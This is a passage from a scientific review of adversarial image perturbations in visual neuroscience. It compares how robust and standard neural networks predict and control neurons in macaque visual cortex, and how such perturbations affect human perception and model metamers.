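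Optimizing against an imperfect model should lead to some overestimation. The search favors perturbations whose effects the model overestimates, so the model's predictions for the chosen perturbations will be too high even if its predictions are accurate on average. Gaziv and colleagues checked how large this bias could be by replacing the monkey with a simulated one, whose "neurons" were units from the same network that the model was built on. The model only had to learn how its units mapped onto the simulated neurons. Even with as many images as ImageNet contains, the ratio of intended to unintended change was a fifth of what the model predicted.

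Errors in the fitted map could thus account for much of the shortfall without any deeper difference between the network and the brain. Such a difference may also exist, and individual monkeys may vary in ways that no single network can capture, but this experiment can't separate these causes. The overprediction does confirm that the estimates of IT sensitivity are lower bounds, because it shows directly that attacks lose strength between the model and the neuron. Guo's group reduced that loss by refitting its model to the perturbed images each day, whereas the model in the 2025 experiments was fitted to photographs alone.

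### What the population experiments add

Gaziv and colleagues extended the evidence from one monkey to three more sets of recordings and found strong effects in all of them. The confirmation is not fully independent, because the work comes from the same laboratory and relies on the same type of network. It also doesn't measure sensitivity at a given budget a second time, because the loss above limits the side effects on the neurons but not the size of the change to the pixels. The researchers describe the perturbations as nearly imperceptible based on looking at them, not on a detection test like the one at an l2 budget of 1.

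Their results show that a perturbation can greatly change the response at one site while barely changing the responses at its recorded neighbors. This makes it more plausible that a large response at one site can coexist with a nearly normal population response. The evidence is only partial because the researchers controlled about ten sites at a time. The perturbations may have had large effects on the millions of unrecorded IT neurons, and the loss did not penalize such effects.

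The effect also held under more natural conditions. In the sixth experiment, the researchers photographed twelve scenes with a smartphone and showed eight crops of each in quick succession, each for about 180 milliseconds, to imitate how the eyes jump around a scene. The shift in the chosen direction averaged 2.9 standard deviations, compared with 3.2 under the usual laboratory conditions. However, each crop needed its own perturbation. The model predicted that a single pattern added to every image would produce no net shift in the chosen direction.

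### Attacks on V4 and V1

There is much less evidence from earlier areas. *Identifying and adaptively perturbing compact deep neural network models of visual cortex* (Cowley, 2022), a conference abstract, describes a similar approach in V4. The researchers used closed-loop experiments to train a 90-million-parameter network to predict V4 responses, compressed it about a thousandfold without losing accuracy, and then used the compressed models to design small image perturbations meant to cause large changes in the neurons' responses. The abstract doesn't report the size of the perturbations or of the resulting changes, so the results can't be compared with the measurements in IT. In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo drove V4 sites beyond their natural levels, but they used synthesized images that didn't have to stay close to a photograph.

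There appears to be no published experiment of this kind in macaque V1, so it is unknown whether V1 neurons are any steadier under attack than the units of an ordinary network. This gap is awkward because the clearest advantage of robust networks is in predicting V1 neurons, and because Dapello and colleagues copied V1's filters and noise to make networks more robust.

Filling the gap would take more than recording from another area, because the same perturbation budget can affect IT and V1 neurons differently. An IT neuron responds to most of an image that is 8 degrees wide, so an attacker has to spread the perturbation over the whole image or choose where to concentrate it. A V1 neuron responds only to a small patch. A patch 1 degree wide would cover 28 by 28 pixels, or 2,352 of the image's 150,528 values. An l2 budget of 1 changes each value by about two-thirds of a brightness step when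 spread over the whole image, but by more than 5 steps when confined to the patch. A V1 neuron could therefore appear more sensitive than an IT neuron only because the attacker can concentrate the whole perturbation in its receptive field. A fair comparison would have to limit the change within each neuron's receptive field as well as the total change.

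## Testing models by using them to control neurons

Gaziv and colleagues used a model to push the activity of IT neurons in chosen directions. Their goal was control, but the same procedure also tests the model. If two models predict a neuron's responses to photographs equally well, an experimenter can use each to design images that should raise or lower the neuron's firing, then check which images work. In IT, robust networks do much better on this test than standard ones, even when both predict the neurons' responses equally well.

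### How different models get the same score

Suppose an IT site responds to the rounded outline of a face. In photographs, that outline nearly always comes with skin and hair. A model that relies on the texture of hair will therefore predict the site's responses almost as well as a model that relies on the outline. Testing both on more photographs won't do much to distinguish them, because the new photographs contain the same combination. The experimenter has to change the outline or the texture without changing the other.

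The flexible regression behind an encoding model makes such substitutions easy. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, cite surveys in which hundreds of models predicted responses in high-level visual cortex with correlations within 0.1 of one another, despite major differences in architecture and training.

A neuron is harder to control with a wrong model. An image designed to raise the model's prediction will exaggerate the features the fitted weights rely on. If the neuron doesn't respond to those features, its firing will stay about the same.

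### Eleven versions of each photograph

Prince and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one. They recorded from two macaques, using electrode arrays in the face patches of IT, clusters of neurons that respond more to faces than to other objects. The photographs came from the Natural Scenes Dataset, a public collection of everyday scenes and human brain scans.

1. Show the monkey the photographs and record the responses.
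2. For each site, fit one encoding model to the standard network and one to the robust network, using the responses to 800 photographs. Check both models on photographs left out of the fit.
3. Select the five most reliable sites and ten photographs to start from.
4. Alter each starting photograph to produce 11 versions. The model's predicted response to them rises in regular steps, from well below its response to the original to well above it. Do this separately for each site and each model.
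5. Show the altered images to the same monkey the next day, and correlate the predicted levels with the recorded responses.

The fourth step uses feature accentuation, a technique that Hamblin, Fel and colleagues developed to show which parts of an image a network's features respond to. An encoding model predicts w · φ(x) + b, so its prediction rises when the activations φ(x) move along the fitted weights w, a direction the researchers call the encoding axis. Feature accentuation follows the gradient of the prediction back through all the network's layers to the pixels, so the altered image depends on how the network computes its features as well as on which features the regression selected.

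Some other groups design images for neurons with an image generator, which restricts the search to natural-looking pictures. This can make the images more effective, but it can also hide a model's faults by keeping the search away from images the model gets wrong. Prince and colleagues used only the encoding model, so their test exposes these faults.

### Robust and standard ResNet-50 in two monkeys

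For many sites, the two encoding models predicted the responses to new photographs almost equally well, but they differed greatly in how well they could be used to control responses. The table gives the correlation between the predicted level and the recorded response, averaged over the ten starting photographs, with the standard deviation across the five sites.

| Animal | Robust ResNet-50 | Standard ResNet-50 |
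|---|---|---|
| First monkey | 0.855 ± 0.055 | 0.470 ± 0.116 |
| Second monkey | 0.711 ± 0.123 | 0.308 ± 0.189 |

A correlation shows how consistently the response rises with the predicted level, but it doesn't show how far. If a model predicts a rise from 20 to 120 spikes per second and the neuron goes from 60 to 70 in even steps, the correlation is still 1. In real recordings the size of the change does matter, because a small change is easily lost in noise. If the response rises in a straight line and the noise is the same for both sets of images, then

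spread of the controlled response / spread of the noise = r / √(1 − r²)

This gives 1.65 for the robust network and 0.53 for the standard one in the first monkey, and 1.01 and 0.32 in the second. By this rough estimate, the robust network's images changed the neurons' responses about three times as much in both animals. The standard network's images also had some effect, so its encoding axis was partly right.

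The altered images from the robust network also had stronger face contours, while the standard network's changes were mostly to local texture such as hair and fur.

Prince and colleagues then designed images on which the two models disagreed as much as possible, with one predicting strong firing and the other suppression. Only the robust network's predictions correlated positively with the recorded responses. Wang (2025), in *Talk at VSS2025 Symposium Model-optimized stimuli*, reports that firing fell when the standard model predicted excitation and the robust model predicted suppression, and rose when the predictions were reversed. The features that the two models share are evidently enough to predict responses to photographs, but among the features they don't share, the robust network's are closer to what the neurons respond to.

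This test is harsh on a fragile model, because searching for the largest disagreement will mostly exploit the weaknesses of whichever model is easier to fool, almost certainly the standard one. Still, an accurate model of a neuron should not be so easy to fool.

The experiments tested only ten sites in two monkeys and compared one pair of networks. All the sites were in face patches, where a preference for contours over fur may matter more than elsewhere. The gap of about 0.4 in both monkeys is unlikely to be due to chance, but these experiments alone can't show that the advantage extends to other parts of cortex or other architectures.

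### Ten networks and three visual areas

The group has since extended the experiment to five macaques and ten networks. Wang (2025, *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*) reports recordings from V3 (an area between V2 and V4), V4 and the front part of IT. The networks included AlexNet, ResNets and vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compare them. Some of the ResNets and transformers were adversarially trained. The monkeys viewed about 1,000 photographs in the first session. Overnight, the researchers fitted the encoding models, chose the layer that best predicted each recording channel, and produced 11 versions of ten starting photographs for the most reliable channels.

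All the networks except AlexNet predicted neural responses to new photographs about equally well, but the images they produced differed substantially. Images from the adversarially trained ResNet and the adversarially trained transformer consistently changed the neurons' activity as intended, with correlations above 0.8 for some channels. These images again emphasized shape, while those from the other networks emphasized texture. The transformer result suggests that the advantage comes from adversarial training rather than from something specific to ResNet-50. The 0.8 figure is for the best channels, not the average, and doesn't show whether control was equally good in V3, V4 and IT.

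The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026), the latest version of the work, uses 11 target firing rates that extend far beyond a neuron's normal range. This is demanding for an encoding model because a regression fitted to photographs has no data on responses that far out.

These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Qian and colleagues, who found that robust networks were no more similar to monkeys than standard networks were in which objects they found hard to classify. The two tests measure different things. Decision variable correlation compares responses to hundreds of different photographs, whereas a control experiment changes one photograph at a time. Adversarial training directly affects how a network responds to small changes to each training image, so it could bring the network closer to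 IT in this respect without changing which objects the network finds hard to classify.

### Why a good predictor can fail at control

Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, explain the gap between prediction and control by noting that linear regression can estimate a feature's weight well only if the feature varies. Some image features, particularly fine detail, vary very little from one photograph to the next, so their weights can be badly wrong. These errors hardly affect predictions for photographs, because the fine detail barely changes, but they matter a great deal when an optimizer changes images along the fitted weights.

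Suppose two features have variances of 100 and 0.01, and a neuron responds only to the first. Its true weights are (1, 0), but the regression returns (1, 3). The prediction error is three times the second feature, so over a set of photographs the error has a variance of 9 × 0.01 = 0.09, compared with 100 for the response. The correlation between prediction and response is therefore 0.9996, and no ordinary test would reveal the mistake.

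Now change an image by one unit along the fitted weights. The vector (1, 3) has length √10, or 3.16, so the step is

(1, 3) / 3.16 = (0.32, 0.95)

The model predicts that the neuron's response will rise by 3.16, but it rises by 0.32 because the neuron responds only to the first feature. The step moves the first feature by 0.03 standard deviations, measured over photographs, and the second by 9.5. The change in the second feature makes the image highly unnatural but does not affect the neuron.

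An error of 3 in the second weight is not far-fetched. In ordinary regression, with n images, noise of standard deviation σ and a feature of variance λ, the typical error in a weight is

σ / √(nλ)

With 800 photographs and σ = 8.5, slightly less than the spread of the neuron's own responses, the error is 0.03 for the first weight and 3 for the second. Reducing the second error to 0.3 would take 80,000 photographs, or only 800 images in which the second feature had a variance of 1. This probably helps explain why the attacks of Guo and colleagues improved so much once they refitted their model to perturbed images, which vary in exactly the features that are almost constant across photographs.

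The example also fits two other findings from Wang and colleagues' larger set of control experiments. The models that failed at control tended to add fine, high-frequency patterns to the images, as expected if their errors were mostly in the weights for fine detail. Some models that couldn't drive neurons with their own images could still predict which images from other models would work. In the example, an accurate model changes only the first feature. If it raises that feature by 3, the faulty model correctly predicts a rise of 3 because its first weight is right.

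Real encoding models usually have some protection against such errors. Ridge regression, the method Wang's group used in the five-macaque study, penalizes large weights and shrinks those on low-variance features most. In the example, a suitable penalty would shrink the second weight from 3 to about 0.27 and leave the first almost unchanged. A unit step would then change the neuron's response by 0.96. However, researchers normally choose the penalty strength by how well the model predicts responses to photographs, and the second weight hardly affects those predictions.

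The example also leaves out the network, because the step changes the features directly, whereas a real optimizer can change only pixels. Suppose a small pixel change moves the second feature ten times as much as the first. Even with the weight of 0.27, the best unit step in pixels then has a predicted effect of 2.9 but an actual effect of only 0.34. If adversarial training made the two features equally sensitive to pixels, the actual effect would rise to 0.96. This could plausibly explain the robust networks' advantage, but the regression account alone doesn't establish it.

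### Whether the comparison favors robust networks

The researchers matched the images by predicted response rather than by how much they differed from the original photograph, and the same example suggests that this complicates the experiments.

| Weights used to design the image | Size of the change to the features | Predicted rise | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
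| Correct, (1, 0) | 3.16 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| Faulty, (1, 3) | 1 | 3.16 | 0.32 |

When both models predict the same rise in the neuron's response, the correct model's image changes the response ten times as much as the faulty model's. Only about a factor of three comes from changing the image in a better direction. The rest comes from changing it more, since the faulty model reaches the predicted rise with a much smaller change. A standard network's predictions also change more easily than a robust network's, so its poor control could be partly due to smaller changes to its images.

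The images on which the models disagreed largely avoid this problem, because both models predicted the response to the same image. The standard model's predictions for these images had the wrong sign, and a change that was too small can't explain that. An experiment with images matched for the size of the change would show how much of the threefold difference in control comes from direction alone. Even if much of it comes from size, the standard model is still wrong about how strongly the neurons will respond.

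### Predicting the network from the neurons

Another test measures how much of a network has no counterpart in the brain. *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (Mineault, 2026) describes a study by Muzellec and Kar that reversed the usual regression, predicting network units from recorded neurons. This worked less well than predicting neurons from units, so the networks seem to contain many features that the neurons lack. An ordinary encoding model can ignore these features, but an optimizer searching for effective pixel changes may still exploit them if they have even small weights.

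According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Discover AI Models May Not Think Like the Brain After All*, the study used 1,320 photographs and realistic synthetic images of objects such as bears, chairs and planes, plus 300 images of the objects as outlines, drawings and other altered forms. The researchers found no such imbalance when they compared the neurons of one brain with those of another. This control matters because recordings cover only a tiny fraction of an area's neurons, which alone could make a network's features hard to predict.

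Muzellec and Kar found that neurons predicted the units of adversarially trained networks better than those of other networks. This result supports the control experiments because it comes from a different method and doesn't depend on designed images. Mineault suggests that the extra features in networks each carry little variance, so they barely affect comparisons weighted by variance. These would be the same kind of feature that causes problems in the regression account.

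### Encoding models of the human brain under attack

Researchers can also attack an encoding model without recording how a brain responds to the resulting images. McNeal and Ratan Murty did this with models of the human brain in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scans of four people from the Natural Scenes Dataset, each of whom had viewed 1,000 photographs three times. fMRI measures changes in blood oxygen in small volumes of tissue called voxels. The models predicted the responses of voxels in three areas, which respond most strongly to faces, bodies and scenes.

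McNeal and Ratan Murty fitted models to 14 ordinary networks and to versions of ResNet-50 adversarially trained with l2 budgets from 0.1 to 5. They measured each model's adversarial sensitivity much as Guo and colleagues did for neurons, but used the predicted response instead of the recorded one. The main budget for this measurement was 5 in l2, equivalent to changing every value in the image by about 3.3 of 255 brightness steps. They judged from pilot data that people would not detect a change of this size.

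Predictions from standard models changed greatly under these attacks. In one example, a barely visible perturbation to a picture of a face pushed the predicted response of the face area outside its expected range. The same perturbation had little or no effect after shuffling, which keeps its size but destroys its pattern. Fitting a model to brain data therefore doesn't remove the fragility of the underlying network. The robust models' predictions changed much less.

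Sensitivity also separated the models more widely than accuracy did. *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose key differences between ANN-based vision encoding models* (McNeal, Deb and Murty, 2025), an earlier version of the work, used an l-infinity budget of 3/255. It reported a variance across models of 0.025 for robustness and 0.002 for accuracy, after scaling for the different units. But separating models more widely doesn't necessarily make a measure a better guide to the brain, since the number of weights in each network would also separate them widely.

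McNeal and colleagues first reported that robust training reduced accuracy on brain data, but the later version of their work describes the accuracies as similar. They also found in the earlier version that a sparse mapping, which uses only a few of the network's features, made predictions up to 51% more stable without reducing accuracy. This is expected under the regression account, since a feature with zero weight can't mislead the optimizer. But sparse mappings may not be enough to give a standard network good control. Wang reports that the group fitted the standard and robust ResNet-50 with both ridge regression and lasso, which sets many weights to zero, and that the robust network still controlled the neurons more precisely.

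### Whether the models share sensitive directions

McNeal and Ratan Murty also tested whether a perturbation computed for one model affected the others. Perturbations from standard models mostly did not. For each model, they then identified the pixel directions that most strongly changed the predicted responses of 50 voxels, and compared these directions between models. The most sensitive directions of different standard models were almost perpendicular, as one would expect of random directions in a space of 150,528 dimensions. Robust models shared more directions with one another.

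The researchers take this as evidence that robust models are closer to the directions that matter in the brain. However, all the robust models were ResNet-50s trained by the same method with different budgets, while the standard models ranged from small convolutional networks to transformers and models trained on images with text. Some of the agreement among the robust models may therefore come from their shared architecture. A fairer comparison would use adversarially trained networks as varied as the standard ones.

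In another analysis, they increased the allowed perturbation size for each model until the predicted response had changed by a fixed amount. The robust models needed much larger perturbations, but these transferred well to other models, and people could interpret them. For example, perturbations that raised the predicted response of the face area made an image more face-like, and those for the scene area turned people into parts of the background. Random noise of the same size had less effect on the other models, so size doesn't fully explain the transfer. But any reasonable model of a face area should respond when a picture becomes more face-like, so this transfer is weak evidence about very small perturbations.

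### Checking the assumption of a stable brain

McNeal and Ratan Murty did not record brain responses to the perturbed images. They assume that brain responses are robust to small, irrelevant changes, and treat the standard models' sensitivity as a clear difference from the brain. They acknowledge that the effect of targeted noise on voxels is unknown.

Small changes to an image can strongly change the response of a single site in macaque IT. Guo and colleagues needed an average l2 budget of only about 2.5 to 4 to make a site respond to a non-preferred picture as strongly as to its preferred ones. McNeal and Ratan Murty allowed a budget of 5. A model of an IT site would be too stable if its predictions hardly changed at budgets of this size.

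The recordings still support part of their conclusion. The IT sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in a standard ResNet-50, so a standard network probably does exaggerate the effect of small perturbations. But units in networks trained with an l2 budget of 3 were already slightly less sensitive than the IT sites, and McNeal and Ratan Murty used budgets up to 5. Beyond some point, more robustness should make a network a worse model of IT. A better criterion would be how closely a model's sensitivity matches the brain's, rather than how low it is.

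A voxel may be less sensitive to adversarial perturbations than a single recording site because it pools a very large number of neurons, and an attack has to shift many of their responses in the same direction to change the total. Gaziv and colleagues showed that a perturbation can strongly excite one site while barely affecting its recorded neighbors, and such a local effect might disappear in a voxel. But neurons in a face area share a preference for faces, and if they are also sensitive to the same image changes, a single perturbation could shift their responses together. Timing may also make a voxel less sensitive. Blood oxygen changes over seconds, so a scan includes later activity that might correct an early error, whereas the recordings in IT stopped 170 milliseconds after the image appeared.

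Image changes can strongly affect neurons without looking meaningful to people. In the experiments of Guo and colleagues, the images that most excited an IT site usually did not come to resemble its preferred category. The meaningful appearance of robust models' perturbations is therefore not enough to show that these models are better at finding the changes that affect voxels. Researchers could test this directly, and measure how sensitive voxels are, by showing people in a scanner perturbations of equal size from robust and standard models, along with shuffled versions.

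## What sensitive neurons imply for perception

A change to an image that people barely notice can strongly alter the response of a single IT site, yet people and monkeys seem to recognize objects reliably. Guo and colleagues offer two possible explanations for this apparent paradox. Primate recognition may be less robust than researchers have assumed, and nobody has shown people or monkeys the perturbations that would reveal this. Or the brain may correct the errors, either by combining signals from many IT neurons or in a later area that receives those signals. Both explanations could be partly true.

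### Whether a stable system needs stable units

Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, accept the recordings but see no paradox. In their view, sensitive sites are surprising only if IT codes object categories sparsely, with a few neurons representing each category, because changing one of those neurons could then change what the animal sees. They assume that the perturbations did not fool the monkey, and conclude that IT must spread category information over many neurons.

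Nobody tested that assumption, because the monkey only had to hold its gaze on a point. The conclusion is still plausible, since researchers can identify objects from the pooled responses of a few hundred IT neurons.

Lonnqvist and colleagues also argue more generally that robust units are neither necessary nor sufficient for a robust system. To see why they are not sufficient, suppose a classifier tells dogs from trucks by subtracting one unit's response from another's. Both units respond mainly to contrast, which varies across photographs with a standard deviation of 1. One unit adds a small dog signal s to this response and the other subtracts it, and s has a standard deviation of only 0.05. A perturbation that raises s by 0.1 moves each unit by about a tenth of its normal spread, so both units look robust. But the difference between them, 2s, has a standard deviation of 0.1 and moves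 by 0.2, which is twice its normal spread, so the classifier's decision is fragile.

Whether sensitive units can support a stable decision depends on how much their weaknesses overlap. Take 100 linear units that all carry the same category signal, so that a decision can use their average. A perturbation δ changes unit i by gᵢ · δ, where gᵢ is the unit's gradient. Let the gradients be equally long, and choose the budget ε so that each unit's own best perturbation shifts it by exactly 1. To change the decision, an attacker needs a single perturbation that works on the average:

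largest shift of the average = ε · ‖g₁ + g₂ + … + g₁₀₀‖ / 100

If all 100 gradients point in the same direction, their sum is 100 times as long as one of them, and the average shifts by 1. If they are all perpendicular, the sum is √100, or 10, times as long, and the average shifts by at most 0.1. Averaging preserves the category signal because every unit carries it. With perpendicular gradients, the attacker would need a perturbation ten times as large to do as much damage to the decision as to a single unit.

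Real neurons probably fall somewhere in between. If c is the average cosine between pairs of gradients (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones), the largest shift for n units is

√[ (1 + (n − 1) · c) / n ]

| Average cosine c | Largest shift, 100 units | Largest shift, 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

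Even with a cosine of 0.1, an attacker can shift the average by about a third as much as they can shift a single unit, and adding thousands more units barely reduces that shift. Having millions of neurons therefore doesn't by itself guarantee that IT supports a stable decision.

### Recordings that would separate the cases

In the linear example, a perturbation designed for one unit shifts any other unit by the cosine between their gradients. Experimenters could therefore estimate the overlap by attacking one site and recording all the others. Guo and colleagues recorded their 21 sites at the same time, so their data should already contain these side effects, but they report only how each perturbation affected its target.

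Gaziv and colleagues measured side effects and found them small, but their search penalized perturbations that changed responses at the other sites. For the single-site experiments, they also favored sites whose responses were only weakly correlated. Their results rule out the possibility that all the sites have the same gradient, because then no perturbation could change the response at one site without changing the rest. The results don't show how much an unrestricted attack on one site would affect the others. In their model, they found no effective perturbation when they allowed no side effects, which suggests that the sites share some of their sensitivity.

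A more direct experiment would attack the decision itself. Researchers could fit a readout that separates dogs from trucks to several hundred sites, design perturbations against that readout, and show them to a monkey trained to report what it sees. There are three informative outcomes:

- The readout barely moves under a budget that strongly affects single sites. Pooling across neurons is then enough to explain stable recognition.
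- The readout moves but the monkey still answers correctly. The correction must then happen later, or in neurons outside the recording.
- The readout moves and the monkey makes the predicted mistake. Recognition is then fragile too.

For the second outcome, longer recordings than those in the published experiments would show whether a response that starts out wrong later returns to normal.

Gaziv and colleagues also raise the possibility that many states of IT correspond to the same percept, since their perturbations moved IT into states that photographs rarely produce, yet the images looked almost unchanged. A perturbation could then move the population a long way in a direction that does not affect perception, and no later correction would be needed. They did not test this by measuring what the monkeys or people saw.

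### Brief glimpses and small biases

So far, the evidence that recognition itself is fragile comes mainly from people. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people images for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of high-contrast patterns that interrupts further processing. People chose between two categories, such as cat and dog. The researchers computed each perturbation against ten standard networks at once, since perturbations that fool many networks are more likely to fool another system. They first passed the networks' input through a simulation of the eye's uneven sharpness, so that the perturbations would not depend on details people can't see. The perturbations had an l-infinity budget of 32/255, large enough to be clearly visible.

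Any visible pattern might make a briefly shown picture harder to recognize, so as a control the researchers turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the image. Flipping preserves the perturbation's size and texture but breaks its alignment with the picture. The flipped perturbations changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images. People made more errors with the upright perturbations than with the flipped ones. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) reanalyzed these data in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* and estimated the increase at 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval).

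In another condition, both answer choices were wrong. For example, people saw an airplane perturbed toward "dog" and had to call it a cat or a dog. They chose the targeted category more than half the time for all three pairs of categories, which simple damage to the image can't explain.

Elsayed and colleagues report that these images generally don't fool people who can look for as long as they like. They suggest that feedback within the visual system may correct the first impression, which would support the second of Guo and colleagues' answers. But they also point out that perturbations designed for feedforward networks may transfer poorly to a brain that has had time to use its feedback connections. In that case, people with unlimited time might still be vulnerable to perturbations nobody has found.

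Unlimited viewing time doesn't remove the effect entirely. When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog task without a time limit, people made errors on 13.5% of the perturbed images and 8.9% of the controls. The researchers acknowledge that the upright perturbations may cause some of this difference by covering parts of the image that people need.

Their main experiments avoided this problem by never asking people to name the object. About 390 people in each experiment saw two altered versions of the same picture side by side, for as long as they wanted, and chose the one that looked more like some category. In the most tightly controlled version, one picture of an omelet might be perturbed toward "cat" and the other toward "truck". People were asked which looked more like a cat and, in other blocks, which looked more like a truck. Someone who just preferred the cleaner image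 would choose the same picture for both questions.

The l-infinity budgets ranged from 2/255 to 16/255. On average, people chose the network-favored image 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance, and the bias grew with the budget. The bias was statistically reliable even at 2/255, but people chose the expected image on only 52% of trials in the omelet-type experiment, compared with 85.3% for a network that had not been used to design the perturbations.

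This is good evidence that people pick up something from very small perturbations. It is much weaker evidence that their recognition is fragile, because people in the experiment had to choose between two nearly identical pictures, where even a slight influence could decide the answer. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked them to classify single perturbed images, people made relatively few errors, even at 16/255.

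### Stronger changes of percept

Those experiments used standard networks to design the perturbations. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) compared a standard ResNet-50 with robust versions trained at l2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. They recruited 119 people online, showed them each image for 200 milliseconds without a mask, and asked them to choose among nine animal categories.

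Perturbations from the standard network had almost no effect on people, but those from the network trained at a budget of 3 had a very large one. At an l2 budget of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the researchers aimed each perturbation at a specific new category, people chose that category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending the photograph with a picture from the target category, within the same budget, did not work.

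| Study | Viewing time | l2 size of the change | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | 63 or 71 ms, then a mask | 48.7 | 4 to 9 points more errors than with flipped perturbations |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, smallest budget | Unlimited | At most 3.5 | Expected image chosen on 52% of trials |
| Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo | 200 ms | 30 | About 90% of answers changed, or 60% moved to a chosen category |

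The choice of model matters more than the size of the perturbation. Elsayed and colleagues used larger perturbations and shorter viewing times but found a much smaller effect.

A budget of 30 is still large. Spread evenly, it changes every value in the image by about 20 of the 255 brightness steps. It is roughly ten times the budget that can reverse an IT site's category preference, and Yuan and colleagues had used budgets in this range to change people's judgments of faces. A perturbation this large can also change what people see simply by adding another object, such as a recognizable cat drawn over a dog, and people who then answer "cat" aren't making a mistake.

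Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo give two reasons to take the result seriously anyway. They estimate that random perturbations of the same size leave recognition intact, and two ordinary ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart in l2 distance. So changes much smaller than the distance between two photographs can alter the percept. The failure of blending shows that these changes are hard to find without a good model. Pasting in a small animal would have been a harder baseline to beat, because it concentrates the change in one place.

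These results partly support the idea that recognition is less robust than researchers had believed. They don't show that it is as fragile as single IT sites, because large changes in perception require a much larger perturbation budget. It took about twice the budget to cause the same number of errors in people as in a second robust network, trained separately in the same way. IT sites, by contrast, were slightly more sensitive than robust units. The two comparisons suggest that something between a single site and a decision makes the system more stable.

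That inference is tentative. The neural data come from a macaque, and the behavioral data come from people. The second network also has the same architecture and training as the network used to design the perturbations, so the perturbations should transfer to it more easily than to a brain. This difference in transfer could account for the entire factor of two.

The effects on people were also largely the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds. If feedback corrected errors of this kind, longer viewing should have reduced them. Feedback may still correct the smaller errors that IT sites make at budgets of 1 to 4, which this experiment was not designed to detect.

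None of these studies refitted its models to people's answers. Guo and colleagues proposed doing this. They had already refitted their model of IT, which made the attacks much stronger. A similar gain in people could substantially reduce the size of the image change needed to alter a percept, so human recognition may be more fragile than the published results show.

### Images that look the same to a network

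Perturbations from robust networks transfer to people much better than those from standard networks, but this doesn't mean that robust networks process images as people do. A perturbation experiment tests whether people react to a change that affects the network. People may also react to many changes that don't affect it.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, looked for such changes. A metamer is a stimulus that differs physically from another but produces the same response. The researchers made metamers for a network in three steps:

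1. Show the network a photograph and store the activations of one layer.
2. Start from an image of random noise and use gradient descent on the pixels to bring that layer's activations as close as possible to the stored ones.
3. Keep the result only if the activations match far better than those of two random photographs and the network gives both images the same label.

All later layers then match as well, because they receive the same input. If the network discards only information that people also discard, people should recognize the object in the metamer. About 20 people in each experiment sorted the images into 16 categories. When the metamers came from standard networks, participants recognized those made from early layers but performed near chance on those from the last layers, many of which looked like noise.

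Adversarial training made the metamers more recognizable in every network tested. Training on random perturbations of the same size did not, so exposure to noisier images doesn't fully explain the benefit. Even so, people recognized late-layer metamers less well than photographs under every training method.

Further gains in robustness did not reliably make metamers more recognizable. Across 26 visual networks, robustness correlated with how recognizable the metamers were (0.73), but mostly because adversarially trained networks did better than the rest on both measures. In a separate set of 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. One version of AlexNet had the simulated V1 of Dapello and colleagues at the front, and another smoothed its signals before each step that reduces their resolution. The two were about equally robust, but people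 recognized the second network's metamers much better.

A network can be robust and still ignore nearly everything people see. Suppose a network responds only to the average brightness of a picture. An l2 perturbation of size 3 can change the average of 150,528 values by at most 3/388, or 0.008, so the network is very robust. But every picture with the same average brightness is a metamer for it, including pure noise. Adversarial training on a classification task rules out anything this crude, because the network also has to tell the categories apart. But the network can still ignore features that people use if other features are enough for the task.

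Feather and colleagues also found no significant correlation between how recognizable a network's metamers were to people and how well the network predicted neurons in V1, V2, V4 or IT, as measured by Brain-Score. Recognition by other networks was a better predictor, since people could usually recognize the metamers that other networks recognized. Much of the information that a network wrongly discards is therefore specific to that network. Individual people might have peculiarities of their own, but making metamers for a person requires access to the activity of that person's neurons.

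### Images built to divide robust classifiers

Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about how well people and networks agree on strange images. Zhou and Firestone (2019) found in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that people could often anticipate the labels networks gave to adversarial images, including some that looked like television static. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) found only weak agreement, which fell to near chance once they controlled for factors such as which images and answers people were offered. They argued that people were mostly making educated guesses from superficial cues such as color. Interpreting any measure of agreement on unusual images therefore requires a close look at how the researchers chose the images.

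This applies especially to the most recent test of robust networks. In November 2026, Reznik and colleagues compared people with four classifiers, all adversarially trained with an l-infinity budget of 4/255, on images designed to make the classifiers disagree. For each image, they picked two classifiers and gave each a different target category, such as lion for one and race car for the other. They then searched for an image x that minimizes

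−log p₁(lion | x) − log p₂(race car | x)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two classifiers assign. The sum is small only if both are confident in their conflicting answers. The researchers did not adjust pixels directly. They used BigGAN, a network that turns a list of numbers into a fairly natural-looking picture, and searched over its inputs. From 2,688 runs plus some extra ones, they kept the 1,008 images that divided the classifiers most clearly within each combination of classifiers and categories.

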